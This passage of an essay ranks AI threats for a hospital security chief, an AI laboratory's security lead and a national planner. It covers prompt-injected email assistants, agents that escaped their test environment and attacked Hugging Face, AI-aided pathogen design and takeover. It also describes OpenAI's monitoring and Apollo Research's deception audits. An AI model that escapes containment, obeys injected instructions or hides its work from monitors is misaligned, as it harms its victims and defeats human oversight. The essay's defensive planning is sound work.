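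time needed to prepare > time between the sign and the harm

OpenAI's experience with Astra shows how short the second period can be. The company said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, and it confirmed that level 25 days later, on 1 September. On 18 August a "significant number" of research tasks involving Astra were still waiting for stronger security. OpenAI's defences weren't ready when the sign came, even though it had published the first version of its framework more than two and a half years earlier, in December 2023.

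OpenAI got the extra time it needed by pausing the work. A laboratory can pause work on its own models, but a hospital can't make an attacker wait, and a government can't easily stop a laboratory in another country. The same amount of warning can therefore be enough for a laboratory and much too little for a hospital or a government.

Learning from the first failure doesn't work if the failure can't be undone. For example, a company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so it has to decide beforehand whether the model's abilities are too dangerous to release.

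Measures that are worth having for other reasons, such as backups, are the easiest to justify, because people can adopt them without agreeing about the risk of AI takeover.

The last criterion is that anyone who adds a threat should state what finding would persuade them to remove it, so that the list doesn't grow forever. For quantum computers, a proof that large ones are physically impossible would be enough. Someone who believes in AI takeover but can't name such a finding is asking for a permanent commitment. Sceptics ought likewise to be able to name a finding that would persuade them to add the threat, and for some of them the events of July already qualify.

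### Four threats and three jobs

These criteria lead to one of four responses. To *act* is to spend money or change how people work now. To *watch* is to choose a warning sign, check it regularly and decide in advance what to do if it appears. To *study* is to fund research on a particular question, usually because nobody knows which measure would help. To *leave out* is to do nothing specific about the threat, preferably after checking that somebody else is responsible for it.

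The table applies these criteria to four threats. The hijacked assistant is the email assistant that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions. The three practitioners are the security chief of a hospital, the security lead at a company that trains the most advanced models, and an official who plans for national emergencies.

| Threat | Hospital security chief | Security lead at an AI laboratory | National risk planner |
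|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked assistant (observed) | **Act:** limit what it can read and send | **Act:** one weakness reaches every customer | **Watch:** how many hospitals share one supplier |
| Agent leaves its test environment (observed) | **Watch:** learn from published incidents | **Act:** isolate, monitor and be ready to stop | **Act:** require reports and give victims a contact |
| AI-aided pathogen design (argued) | **Leave out:** infection control prepares for outbreaks | **Act:** test models and restrict dangerous help | **Act:** screen DNA orders and improve detection |
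| Takeover by a superintelligent system (argued) | **Leave out:** no hospital control would change it | **Act:** on the steps inside the company | **Study:** find a reliable sign and draft powers |

The hospital's security chief would leave superintelligence out of his column, even if it worries him greatly, because he can't name anything he would do differently at work. He would include the hijacked assistant because attackers already use prompt injection against agents in real use, the hospital can add an approval step within weeks, and an assistant with access to patients' records could do serious harm. He could take it off his list if suppliers showed that their models no longer confuse text with commands, and if a year of hostile tests confirmed it.

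He can't ignore escaped agents completely, since a hospital could be the next target after Hugging Face. But hospital staff would see the same signs as with a human intruder, such as stolen credentials and strange activity on their servers, and most of the same defences would apply. He only needs to check whether published incidents involve methods his defences would miss. If they do, he would need to act.

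Preparing for a pathogen is the job of the security chief's medical colleagues, who prepare for an outbreak in much the same way whether it came from a laboratory or a bat. The security chief's job is to keep the computers running while half the staff are ill, which should already be in his plans.

### The laboratory

The laboratory's security lead acts on all four threats, mostly because she controls the place where they begin, and she has the most to do.

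OpenAI's changes since July give an idea of what guarding against escaped agents requires. The company now separates risky work from the internet so that breaking into one component shouldn't be enough to get out. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. The company estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

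In July the agents were active for more than a week before OpenAI noticed. Noticing within an hour would be a big improvement, but that is a target, and outsiders haven't shown that the system meets it. The laboratory could take this threat off the list for a particular model if independent testers, with plenty of time and a real incentive, repeatedly failed to escape, but it would have to put the threat back on the list for the next model.

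The evidence for acting on pathogens is weaker, but the potential consequences are worse. In 2024 RAND's teams found that a language model made little difference to their plans for an attack, and Chin wrote in September 2025 that nobody had credibly claimed that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons. OpenAI nonetheless set two thresholds in advance. A model reaches the High level when it gives a person with only basic training meaningfully more help in making a *known* biological or chemical weapon than the tools of 2021 could. It reaches the Critical level when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or when it can do all the laboratory work through connected equipment without a person. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before releasing a model at the High level, and says it will halt development at the Critical level until it has worked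 out what safeguards would be adequate.

These thresholds are a good example of preparing for a threat that is supported by argument but has not happened. They specify the warning sign, who would benefit and the response, and the company can test each model it trains against them.

Takeover is a harder case, because there is no agreed causal path past the first few steps. The laboratory can still act on those steps. An agent that hides its work, switches off a monitor or leaves itself a way back in would be a problem even if takeover were impossible, so it is worth looking for such agents. In November OpenAI agreed to have Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, check four claims. The claims, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are that training didn't reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests don't provoke them to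 do so, that they haven't tried to do so while in use inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

If Apollo confirmed all four claims, that would come as close as any finding could to moving takeover down the list. Cotra's story of a hidden operation inside an AI company would then look considerably less likely for the models Apollo examined. If Apollo disproved the last claim, the laboratory would have to stop relying on the written reasoning that has been so useful to investigators.

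### The national planner

The planner has more power than the others but less information. He can leave most hijacked assistants to the organisations that use them. They become a national problem if 200 hospitals use the same assistant and one message can hijack it at all of them, so he should find out how many hospitals share an assistant. He could decide now to require tests of any product that, say, at least a quarter of the country's hospitals depend on. That threshold is arbitrary, but it will be easier to defend if he sets it before a disaster.

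Escaped agents warrant action because their victims, like Hugging Face, may not know whose model attacked them. A duty to report such incidents and a phone line staffed at weekends would cost very little, and both would also help against human attackers.

Pathogens meet his criteria more clearly than anything else in the table. Suppose it takes four years to build the capacity to make vaccines quickly, and a worrying test result from an AI model would give only one year's warning. He should then start before any model produces that result. Natural pandemics justify most of the expense anyway. None of this shows that AI has made an attack likely, and he shouldn't claim otherwise to get the money.

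The remaining threat, takeover, is the worst in the table, so *study* may look like a feeble response. Two of the criteria favour acting now, as Soares wants, because the harm would be irreversible and governments need years to write laws and agree treaties. But most of the cheap measures against takeover are in the row on escaped agents, where the planner is already acting. The other measures, such as halting the development of the most advanced models, are so expensive that the planner can't use the criteria to decide whether to take them without an estimate of how likely takeover is.

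Studying a threat should at least give planners an indicator they can trust. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the company's logarithmic scale and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects another large change in ability between 0.70 and 0.68. Pachocki wants companies to agree on a level that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor their models better.

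A figure like that is attractive to a planner because he could write it into a rule, but Pachocki gives several reasons for caution. Companies measure it on different texts, a given score doesn't correspond to any particular ability, and letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without changing its score. OpenAI also measures its models on its own private code, which other people can't check. The planner would need staff who can make such measurements themselves. The Federation of American Scientists likewise wants agencies to be able to judge claims about AI without depending entirely on the companies.

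He could reasonably give the study a year to answer three questions: which sign would appear early enough, which powers the government would need when it appeared, and how long it would take to obtain them. If obtaining the powers would take longer than the likely warning period, he should ask for them at once, even if he hopes never to use them.

### When the responsible party has reasons not to act

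In the takeover row, only the laboratory acts, and it has the strongest commercial reasons to play the danger down. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to admit this publicly, show that the overall risk didn't rise meaningfully, and remain more careful than the competitor, but it decides for itself whether it has met these conditions.

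Nuclear operators don't choose which attackers they must defeat, and an AI laboratory probably shouldn't either. The outside assessors from Apollo who started work at OpenAI in November are a modest step in that direction. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unflattering. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but notes that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Apollo has committed to listing the questions it couldn't assess, and a national planner should read that list before the conclusions.
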